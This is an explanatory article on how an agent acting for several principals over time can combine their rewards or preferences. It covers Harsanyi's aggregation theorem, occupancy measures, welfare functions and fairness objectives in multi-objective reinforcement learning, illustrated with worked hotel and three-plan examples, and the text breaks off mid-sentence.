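# Acting for several principals over time: adding up their rewards or aggregating their preferences

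## What it means to act for several principals over time

An agent acts for several principals when it makes decisions on behalf of people or groups who want different things from it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the example of an assistant that plans a family's holiday. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists and philosophers, has long studied how a group can make a single choice. But an AI agent usually makes a series of choices, each of which changes what it can do next, and its principals bear the consequences of the whole series.

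Work on this version of the problem is fairly recent. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) considered individuals, companies or states that jointly obtain an agent and want to know how much it will prioritise each of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a robot that helps several humans whose preferences may differ widely. A robot serving one human can share that human's goal, but a robot serving several cannot match everyone's preferences perfectly, so somebody has to decide what it should maximise.

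Language models have made the question practical, since companies now build them into tools that whole teams use. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to one score, and that chat interfaces have a single slot for "the user". They tested 26 models on cases such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The most capable models often failed to keep a stable order of priority among conflicting users. The users' authority levels and the company's overall goals fixed the right answer in advance, so the result measures how well a model follows a given rule. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how an agent should weigh its principals without such a rule.

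### The model

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. When there are several principals, they share the states, actions and probabilities, but each principal $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s,a)$, which scores action $a$ in state $s$.

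*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates nearly every definition. Alice and Bob own a hotel together. There are two states, the old hotel and the expanded hotel. In the old hotel, the agent can carry on, which earns each owner 3 million dollars a year, or expand, which costs each owner a one-time 1 million. After the expansion, each earns 6 million a year.

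A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Examples are "expand at once", "never expand", and "each year, carry on with probability one quarter and otherwise expand".

A reward is the score for one step, and the return is the total over time. Because later rewards usually count for less, the return multiplies each one by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

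$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value. Alice's discount factor is 2/3, so a million next year is worth two thirds of a million to her now. Never expanding gives her a return of 3/(1 − 2/3) = 9 million, and expanding at once gives her 11 million. Bob is less patient. His discount factor is 1/3, so never expanding gives him 4.5 million and expanding at once gives him 2 million. Alice therefore prefers to expand at once and Bob prefers never to expand, even though they receive identical payments every year.

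The next definition is more technical, but much of the later mathematics rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, $t$ steps after the start, an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1, so that, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) puts it, the measure is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Take "expand at once" with Alice's discount factor. One third of the weight falls on the year of expansion and two thirds on all the years afterwards. Multiply each weight by its reward and add: (1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(6) = 11/3. Dividing by $1-\gamma$, which is 1/3, gives 11 again.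 In general the return is the dot product of occupancy and reward, up to that constant:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

The formula puts everything the agent does in $d_\pi$ and everything principal $i$ wants in $R_i$. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) recovers a policy from its occupancy measure by dividing each action's occupancy in a state by the state's total occupancy (in states the policy never visits, any rule will do). The agent can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies, and the set of all occupancy measures, called the occupancy polytope, can serve as the list of candidates in an election.

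In the hotel example, however, the weights for the same policy under Bob's discount factor are two thirds and one third, the reverse of those under Alice's. A policy has a single occupancy measure for all the principals only if they share a discount factor, and most of the formal work assumes that they do.

Last, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. If the hotel's agent tosses a coin between expanding at once and never expanding, Alice's expected return is 10 and Bob's is 3.25. If the agent instead waits one year and then expands, Alice gets about 10.3 and Bob about 3.7. Both prefer the second policy, so the coin toss is not Pareto optimal.

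### Three plans

Pareto optimality removes wasteful policies and usually leaves many others standing. Suppose that an agent acts for another Alice and Bob, and that it can follow one of three plans with these returns:

| Plan | Alice's return | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 0.8 |

All three are Pareto optimal. Which plan should the agent follow?

### Four places to settle the conflict

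Researchers disagree about whether the agent should combine the principals' rewards at each step, their total rewards over time, their rankings of whole policies, or the actions each of them wants.

The simplest method is to add the rewards. The agent forms one reward function, $R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$, with a fixed weight $w_i$ for each principal, and then acts as if it had a single principal. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, defend a reward of this kind with equal weights and derive it from axioms of social choice theory, up to a rescaling that preserves the order of options. Fickinger and colleagues have their robot maximise the sum of the humans' payoffs, and Bahmani and colleagues also define social welfare as a sum. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies a common normalisation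 to the stakeholders' utilities, then averages them into one objective for allocating donor hearts. The best-known argument for adding is Harsanyi's theorem. As Critch and Russell state it, a Pareto-optimal policy for principals with shared beliefs maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

If the principals share a discount factor, it makes no difference whether the agent adds at each step or at the end. The return is linear in the reward, so the weighted sum of the returns equals the return of the weighted sum:

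$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With almost any non-linear formula for combining stakeholders' rewards, applying it at each step can give a very different result from applying it to the totals. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) record each stakeholder's rewards separately and add them up over time into a return. They then apply a welfare function, a formula that turns the list of returns into one number. They stress that one cannot apply a non-linear formula to the reward at each step. For example, say an agent gives Alice one unit today and Bob one unit tomorrow, and the formula multiplies their scores. The product is 1 × 0 = 0 on each day, so a daily calculation rates the plan as worthless, but the product of the two totals is 1. The welfare functions that Vamplew and colleagues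 discuss include the Nash welfare function, which takes the geometric mean of the returns, and the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) prefer combining the principals' rankings of policies to combining their raw rewards. Each principal ranks whole policies by their return, and the agent treats the policies as candidates in an election. It might use the Borda count, which gives a candidate points according to its position in each voter's ranking. Alamdari et al. call the sum of rewards a "naïve answer". Doubling one principal's reward function can change which policy the sum selects, even though that principal's ranking stays the same.

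Other approaches resolve the conflict by voting on each decision. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), the voters are moral theories rather than people, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in it. At every time step, the theories vote for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest weighted vote. These votes need not be short-sighted, since they can depend on the long-run total expected to follow each action under the theory. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) also considers human voters, and aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size. If the most popular option wins every round, a fixed bloc of 51% decides every round. Under the paper's rules, if a fifth of a university department always backs candidates from one research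 field, that field should get at least one hire in every five.

### Why a chain of decisions is harder than one vote

Combining several people's preferences is difficult even in a single vote. The Stanford chapter describes a social choice function, which takes everyone's ranking of the options and returns a winner, and shows that different functions can pick different winners from the same ballots. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x (the Condorcet paradox). An agent that acts for several principals over time faces these problems and others.

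One difficulty with voting directly over policies is the number of options. A policy has to name an action for every state, so with 20 states and 4 actions in each there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. Nobody can rank that many, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues therefore call a direct vote over policies "patently impractical", although they favour the idea behind it and devote most of their paper to finding a way around this problem. If policies can also randomise, there are infinitely many of them.

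Early choices also limit later ones. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that philosophers who write about moral uncertainty typically let the decision-maker choose among whole possible worlds. An agent in an MDP can only take small actions, which shape the decisions it faces later. A rule that looks sensible for one decision can therefore give bad results over many. One such rule is that the agent should never pick an option if everyone prefers another. Kulkarni and Neth reject it for single steps because an option that everyone likes less today may lead to a much better future. In the hotel example, each owner pays 1 million in the year of expansion instead of earning 3 million, so judging by that year's takings alone, both would vote against it every year. Yet if Bob were as patient as Alice, both would be better off with the expansion.

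Kulkarni and Neth contrast their view with that of an earlier paper by Parkes and Procaccia, who held that an organisation should not make a choice when all its members prefer another at that point. Such unanimity is weak evidence of what the agent should do if the members are ranking only one year's payoff. It is much harder to dismiss if they are ranking returns, because an agent that goes against it has chosen a policy that is not Pareto optimal.

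Links between decisions also complicate fair shares. Chandak and colleagues assume that decisions are independent, but acknowledge that in many applications the issues are not completely separable. If one early decision determines most of what follows, a group could win its full share of the votes and still get very little of what it wanted.

Finally, principals may differ in how patient they are, as the hotel's owners do. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves from a set of axioms that when discount factors may vary, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine the principals' rewards. Principals may also hold different beliefs about what the agent will observe. Critch and Russell show that Pareto optimality then requires the weight on each principal to change over time according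 to how well that principal's predictions fit what the agent observes.

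## The case for summing rewards

The argument for adding up rewards starts from two demands on the agent. It should choose as consistently as one rational person would, and it should be indifferent between two courses of action whenever all its principals are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that an agent that meets both demands must rank its options in the same order as some weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

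### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi took his standard of consistency from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms concern lotteries: random choices among options, such as "toss a coin, then follow plan A on heads and plan B on tails". Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives Harsanyi's reason for including lotteries, which is that a society always faces uncertainty. So does an agent in an MDP. There are four axioms:

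- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Independence: someone who prefers p to q also prefers a 30% chance of p to a 30% chance of q, if the other 70% is the same in both cases (and likewise for any other percentage).
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

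Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when one can give each option a number, its utility, such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The utility of a coin toss between p and q is the average of their utilities. A principal who ranks policies by expected return fits this description, with the return as the utility.

Harsanyi required the axioms of every principal and also of the aggregate, meaning the ranking by which the agent acts. His other premise was Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. If $V_i$ is the utility of principal $i$ and $V$ that of the agent, it follows that for every lottery $p$

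$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

with one constant $c$ and one set of weights $w_i$ throughout.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, who supply a proof that needs only elementary algebra. It works well on the three plans from the previous section, whose returns for Alice and Bob were 10 and 0 (A), 0 and 1 (B), and 7 and 0.8 (C). Suppose that the agent's own utilities for A, B and C are 10, 10 and 15. A weighted sum that reproduces them has to satisfy three equations:

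$$c + 10w_1 = 10, \qquad c + w_2 = 10, \qquad c + 7w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 15$$

The solution is $c = 0$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$. Different utilities on the right would have given different weights, but a solution would still exist, because there are three unknowns and the three plans do not lie on one line. We have not yet used Pareto indifference.

Adding a plan D that gives Alice 3 and Bob 0.2 makes four equations for three unknowns, so a solution is no longer guaranteed. The weights above give D a score of 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5, and the agent's utility for D, $V(D)$, must also be 5. A coin toss between A and B gives Alice an expected 5 and Bob an expected 0.5, and so does a coin toss between C and D. Both principals are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, and by Pareto indifference the agent is too. This means the average of 10 and 10 must equal the average of 15 and $V(D)$, so $V(D)$ is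 5.

The general proof repeats this step for every option beyond a starting set just large enough to determine the constant and the weights. The returns of each further option are a combination of the starting options' returns, with coefficients that add up to 1 (for D, the combination is A + B − C). Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing both sides by the sum of their coefficients, which is the same on each side, turns each side into a lottery. All the principals are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the agent's utility for the further option must be the same combination of its utilities for the starting options. The weighted sum therefore fits the further option as well.

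The premises so far allow negative weights. Pitis chooses Pareto indifference partly because it lets the aggregate go against the wishes of a sociopath. Excluding negative weights requires the stronger premise that the agent prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Hosoya proves that the weights can all be chosen positive exactly when this premise holds. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an aggregate that satisfies Pareto indifference only within a small tolerance is still approximately a weighted sum.

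### The geometric argument

Critch and Russell derive weighted sums by assuming only that the agent's policy is Pareto optimal and that the agent can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start and following it to the end. They do not assume that the agent has a utility function.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose horizontal coordinate is Alice's expected return, $J_1$, and whose vertical coordinate is Bob's, $J_2$. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the achievable points form a convex polygon. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the polygon's upper right edge. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it that leaves the whole polygon on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The policy at that point maximises $w_1J_1 + w_2J_2$, because a policy with a higher weighted sum would lie beyond the line.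 Critch and Russell call this result the Polytope Lemma.

If Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is $w$, plan C scores at least as high as plan A when 7 + 0.8$w$ ≥ 10, or $w$ ≥ 3.75. It scores at least as high as plan B when $w$ ≤ 35. Plan C therefore has the highest score when $w$ is between 3.75 and 35, plan A when $w$ is smaller, and plan B when $w$ is larger.

The argument requires that the agent can randomise between plans. If it cannot, and its only options are A, B and a plan E that gives Alice 4 and Bob 0.5, then E is Pareto optimal but no weighted sum of their rewards selects it. E scores at least as high as A only if Bob's weight is at least 12 times Alice's, and at least as high as B only if Bob's weight is at most 8 times Alice's. If the agent can randomise, following A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise gives Alice 4 and Bob 0.6 on average, so E is no longer Pareto optimal.

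Critch and Russell state the lemma as an "if and only if" and allow weights of zero, but with a zero weight, a policy that maximises the sum may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose there are two policies. Both give Alice 10, but the first gives Bob nothing and the second gives him 0.5. If Bob's weight is zero, both policies maximise the sum, although the first is worse. This cannot happen when all the weights are positive, because any improvement for Bob that doesn't hurt Alice raises the sum. Since the set of achievable returns has finitely many corners, every Pareto optimal policy also maximises some sum whose weights are all positive, so the lemma holds in both directions if zero weights are excluded.

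### Who sets the weights, and may they change?

The lemma also applies to policies chosen without adding rewards. Suppose that the principals vote on whole policies and the winner is Pareto optimal. If they share their beliefs and their discount factor, the winning policy also maximises some weighted sum of their rewards. One can work out the weights from that policy after the vote, whereas someone who adds rewards fixes the weights first and accepts the resulting policy. The two camps disagree about who should set the weights and whether the weights may change when the agent moves to a new environment.

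To see what turns on the second point, suppose that the same agent may get either of two jobs:

| Plan | First job: Alice, Bob | Second job: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 10 |
| C | 7, 0.8 | 0.8, 7 |

In both jobs, Alice prefers A to C and C to B, and Bob has the opposite ranking. A rule that depends only on these rankings and picks the compromise would choose C both times. For C to have the highest weighted sum of rewards, Bob's weight must be between 3.75 and 35 times Alice's in the first job and between about 0.03 and 0.27 times Alice's in the second, so no fixed weights would select C in both.

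An advocate of fixed weights can point out that this leaves both principals worse off. If the two jobs are equally likely, choosing C in each gives Alice and Bob an expected 3.9. An agent with equal weights would choose A in the first job and B in the second, giving each of them an expected 5. Nobody has to compare Alice's units with Bob's to see that this is better, since each gains on their own scale. Before they know which job the agent will get, both should want fixed weights. The argument counts against holding a fresh vote in each environment, but not against voting as such, because the principals could vote once on a policy that covers both jobs, and their options would then include the same improvement.

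Peitler and Schlag derive two rules that differ on this question. Both rescale each person's utility so that the worst option counts 0 and the best counts 1, and then add the results. One rule takes the best and worst from the options now available, and it would choose C in both jobs. The other takes them from everything that could ever be available. If that means the six plans in the table, both principals' utilities run from 0 to 10, so the weights are equal and the rule chooses A and then B. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule for bargaining and the second for policymaking, partly because the second keeps a policymaker's successive decisions consistent. An agent in an MDP also makes successive decisions, so much the same reason applies to it.

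Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but he argued separately for equal weights. He considered a person choosing a society with an equal chance of becoming each of its members. He thought that a rational person would maximise expected utility and so would give everyone's utility the same weight. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets this argument beside that of the philosopher John Rawls, who started from a similar point but concluded that the worst-off person should be made as well off as possible. Harsanyi's argument also makes the large assumption that utilities can be compared between people.

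### One ordinary MDP

Once somebody has chosen the weights, the summed reward $R$ turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The value of a state is then the best that the agent can still achieve from it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

Suppose both owners of the hotel in the previous section have Alice's discount factor of 2/3. Their combined reward is 6 million for a year of carrying on, −2 million for the year of expanding and 12 million for every year after that. The expanded hotel is worth 12/(1 − 2/3) = 36 million. Expanding now is worth −2 + (2/3)(36) = 22 million, and waiting a year first is worth 6 + (2/3)(22), or about 20.7 million, so the agent should expand at once.

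The calculation does not depend on how long the hotel has been open or what each owner has earned so far. Past rewards are a fixed amount in the sum, so they cannot affect which continuation is best, and the agent needs to look only at the current state. An agent that multiplied the owners' totals would have to remember them, because it would favour whoever was behind. In the earlier example with 20 states and 4 actions, an agent that adds rewards has to find 20 values instead of comparing about 1.1 trillion policies. If the discount factors differ, however, the best policy may need memory, as Bahmani and colleagues show.

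Reducing everything to a single reward fits the reward hypothesis, a broader claim about reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to maximise reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step could be defined as the resulting change in utility. But such a reward may depend on everything that happened before.

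To get a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Suppose that a step $t$ comes first, followed by one of two histories. The axiom requires the first step to shrink the difference in utility between the two by the same factor $\gamma(t)$, whichever two histories they are. The five axioms together hold exactly when there is a reward $r$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

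where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. If the principals share $\gamma$, a weighted sum of their equations has the same form, so one Markovian reward can serve them all.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss goals that seem to need several rewards, such as those of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They grant that several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, but only goals that violate an axiom. For example, suppose the agent must maximise Alice's return while keeping Bob's expected return at 0.5 or more. In the first job above, it prefers B to A, because A leaves Bob with nothing. Now suppose each plan is mixed with B, with a probability of one half for each part. Mixing A with B gives Alice 5 and Bob 0.5, which meets Bob's minimum, while mixing B with itself still gives Alice 0. The agent now prefers the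 mixture that contains A, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

It is disputable whether that counts against the minimum or against the axiom. Many people would want such a guarantee for Bob, and they may well be more confident in it than in independence.

Some goals also fail the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markovian reward can express certain tasks. Suppose an agent hands out a morning slot and an afternoon slot, and a principal wants Alice and Bob to have one each, in either order. If the reward for the afternoon cannot depend on who had the morning, the two fair schedules have the same combined score as the two unfair ones, so the fair schedules cannot both score higher than the unfair ones. Including the morning's recipient in the state fixes this, because the agent can then earn a reward for alternating. Summing can accommodate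 a good deal of fairness this way, but somebody has to foresee what the state must record.

### Diamond's objection

Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked the ethical meaning of the sum or its indifference to distribution, the two debates that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) identifies. The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection about distribution in 1967. Suppose the agent has one indivisible gift, worth 1 to Alice and 1 to Bob. It can give the gift to Alice or toss a coin to decide who gets it. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) recounts, a sum with equal weights gives both options the same value, but fairness seems to favour the toss.

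Changing the weights does not help. Suppose the agent strictly prefers the toss to giving Alice the gift. Both options include a 50% chance that Alice gets it, so by independence the agent must prefer giving it to Bob over giving it to Alice. If the agent also prefers the toss to giving Bob the gift, the same reasoning shows that it must prefer giving the gift to Alice over giving it to Bob, which is a contradiction. Peitler and Schlag use this argument to show that two famous bargaining solutions, including John Nash's rule of maximising the product of the gains, cannot come from any ranking that satisfies the axioms.

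Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others must meet higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, answered that he did not see why a higher standard should require the independence axiom. Sen's answer seems stronger, because Diamond had questioned whether independence is part of rationality for a group.

A stronger reply concerns what the agent does next. Suppose it prefers tossing a coin to giving the gift directly to either Alice or Bob, and Alice wins the toss. By the same preference, it should now toss again rather than hand over the gift. Unless it remembers that Bob has had his chance, it will never hand over the gift. If the state does include the toss, however, "Alice received the gift after a fair toss" and "Alice simply received the gift" are different outcomes, and the first can carry a higher reward.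 An agent that sums rewards can then prefer the toss without violating independence. But somebody must decide how much a fair chance is worth, and if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever the axiom has an unwelcome implication, the axiom rules out very little.

In Diamond's basic example, the agent could also break ties by tossing a coin, but this only helps when the options are exactly tied. If the gift's value to Alice rises from 1 to 1.01, an agent with equal weights will certainly give her that gift and every later one like it. *What is the general Welfare?* notes more generally that Harsanyi's thought experiment treats people equally beforehand but does not protect anyone from an extremely unequal outcome.

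### Sen's objection

Sen also objected that the numbers in the sum may not measure welfare. In the first job, plan C has a utility of 7 for Alice, on a scale where A has 10 and B has 0, so she is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. C might give her 70% of the welfare that A does, or it might give her only half as much and have a utility of 7 because she dislikes risk. Her choices among lotteries would be the same either way. On this view, Harsanyi proved that the agent adds up utilities, but he did not prove what utilitarians wanted, which is that it adds up welfare.

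In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) holds, as Sen does, that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, so its utilities only represent a ranking of lotteries, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires utilities whose differences are meaningful. John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi with an argument from formal measurement theory. Weymark concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had missed, but he does not accept that it justifies Harsanyi's conclusion.

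Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning the idea of well-being behind Sen's objection. Sen assumes that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity, so that one can ask whether utility matches it. Greaves argues that the term was never that precise. If so, Harsanyi had no further fact to establish, and he went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

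Sen's objection matters less to someone building an agent than to a moral philosopher. The derivation from the axioms is valid whatever the utilities measure, so an agent that satisfies the axioms still acts on some weighted sum of utilities. The objection matters when someone claims that equal weights give each principal's welfare equal importance, because that claim needs an argument about how to compare the principals' scales, which the theorem does not provide.

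Hosoya considers a second kind of utility, whose differences measure how much better one option is than another. By a parallel theorem, society's ranking is a weighted sum of these utilities too. He proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide if both theorems apply. That would answer Sen, but Hosoya finds it suspicious that attitudes to risk and strengths of improvement should turn out to be the same thing. He traces the coincidence to Pareto indifference. If a gamble affects only Alice's money, everyone else is indifferent to it, so the agent has to evaluate it exactly as she would. Hosoya thinks people who act on behalf of society should be more careful than they are with their own affairs, which Harsanyi's premises don't allow.

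## The case for keeping objectives separate and applying a fairness formula

Under an equally weighted sum, a policy that gives one principal 10 and the other nothing scores higher than a policy that gives each of them 4. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) use this comparison in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* to argue for a different objective. They also imagine a logistics company whose agent learns to maximise completed deliveries. Total deliveries rise, but service to some locations gets much worse. When the engineers raise the weights on those locations, the agent starts to neglect others.

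Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the principals' rewards separate. For each action, the agent learns to predict one return per principal, and a welfare function combines these returns into one number. Vamplew and colleagues explain that the agent needs to learn only one policy if the designers can fix the welfare function in advance. If the designers cannot state it, or if it may change, the agent can learn a set of policies with different trade-offs and leave the choice between them until later.

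Having a set of policies also makes it easier to correct a bad choice. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that observes the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches to another policy without retraining.

### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

The Pareto front consists of the returns of all the Pareto optimal policies. In the example from the earlier sections, plan A returns 10 for Alice and 0 for Bob, plan B returns 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and plan C returns 7 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob. If the agent can randomise between these plans, the front is two line segments, one from A to C and one from C to B.

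*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of policy set. A Pareto coverage set reaches every point on the front, while a convex coverage set only has to contain a best policy for every positive weighted sum. Here, A, B and C are enough for a convex coverage set.

Every point on the front maximises some weighted sum, which is the geometric argument for summing, but many points share the same weights. Following A or C with equal probability gives Alice 8.5 and Bob 0.4. That mixture has the highest weighted sum only if Bob's weight is exactly 3.75 times Alice's, and at that ratio A, C and every mixture of the two are tied. An agent that adds rewards has no reason to pick the midpoint, and a tiny change in the weights makes it choose A or C alone.

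Kubo and colleagues avoid this with a formula that starts from an ideal point, the most each principal could get under any policy. Here that is 10 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The agent multiplies each principal's shortfall from the ideal by that principal's weight, then makes the largest result as small as possible. If Bob's weight is 2.5 times Alice's, the agent picks the midpoint between A and C, where Alice's shortfall of 1.5 equals 2.5 times Bob's shortfall of 0.6. Any move along the front makes one of the weighted shortfalls larger. Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of the formula and prove that each set of positive weights then leads to a single list of returns, which changes gradually as the weights change.

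A complete set of policies can be too large to compute. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) notes that the number of Pareto optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) proposes a smaller portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for each of a wide range of welfare functions, though somebody must still choose a policy from it.

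### The formulas

Write $v_i$ for the return of principal $i$. The Nash welfare function is the geometric mean of the returns:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(v) = (v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n)^{1/n}$$

Plans A and B each leave somebody with nothing, so both score 0. Plan C wins with a score of √5.6, or about 2.4. Changing one principal's units does not affect the choice. If we count Bob's return in units a tenth of the size, every product is multiplied by ten and C still wins, whereas an equally weighted sum switches from A to C. But the formula does depend on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to Bob's return under every plan would make A the winner.

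The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \cdots \le v_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones more weight:

$$W_{\text{Gini}}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, v_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \cdots > w_n > 0$$

Each weight applies to a rank in the order of returns, so swapping Alice's and Bob's returns doesn't change a plan's score. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, plan C scores higher than plan A, 2.04 to 2, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, plan A scores higher, 3 to 2.66. So the designers still have to decide how steeply the weights should fall.

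Maximin puts all the weight on the worst-off principal:

$$W_{\text{min}}(v) = \min_i v_i$$

Among the three plans, maximin selects C. But if the agent can randomise, the maximin policy is to follow B about 86% of the time and C otherwise, which gives each principal about 0.97. Compared with C, Alice loses six units and Bob gains less than a fifth of one. Maximin also ranks policies only by their lowest return, so two policies can tie even if one is better for all the other principals. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on.

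Lexicographic priority puts the principals themselves in order. The agent first finds all the policies that are best for Alice, and among those it picks the best for Bob:

$$\Pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi), \qquad \Pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_2(\pi)$$

If Alice comes first, the agent follows A. The rule suits cases where one principal has authority over another, such as the chief executive and the engineer in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It is hard to defend as a way of sharing between equals, because the smallest gain for Alice outweighs any loss for Bob. It also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because any chance of a gain for Alice, however small, is better than a sure gain for Bob, so no probability makes the two equally good.

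A single family contains several of these functions. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, use a version equivalent to

$$W_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the Nash welfare function, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. Fan and colleagues point out that for every $p$ below 1, moving some return from a better-off principal to a worse-off one raises welfare, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle. Such transfers don't change a plain sum.

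Someone who favours summing could object that a fairness formula is only a way of choosing weights, and for expected returns this is largely correct. Near any list of returns, the Nash welfare function behaves like a sum in which each principal's weight is 1 divided by that principal's return. At plan C the weights are 1/7 for Alice and 1/0.8 for Bob, so Bob's is 8.75 times Alice's. A weighted sum selects C when this ratio is between 3.75 and 35.

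Kubo and colleagues build their algorithm on this fact. In each round, they compute the weights from the current returns, then improve the weighted sum while staying close to the previous policy. They disagree with advocates of fixed weights mainly because they let the weights depend on what the environment allows each principal to have.

### Expected returns or realised returns

Suppose an agent gives one unit to either Alice or Bob at each of two steps, with no discounting. It could toss a fair coin at each step, alternate between the two, or toss a coin once and give both units to the winner.

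| Policy | Expected returns | Product of the expected returns | Expected product of the realised returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss at each step | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss once | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a toss at each step, Alice gets both units a quarter of the time and Bob gets both a quarter of the time, and in these cases the product is 0. In the other half of cases each gets one unit and the product is 1, so the expected product is 0.5. Taking the square root of each product, which gives the Nash welfare function, doesn't change these numbers.

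In general the designers have to choose between

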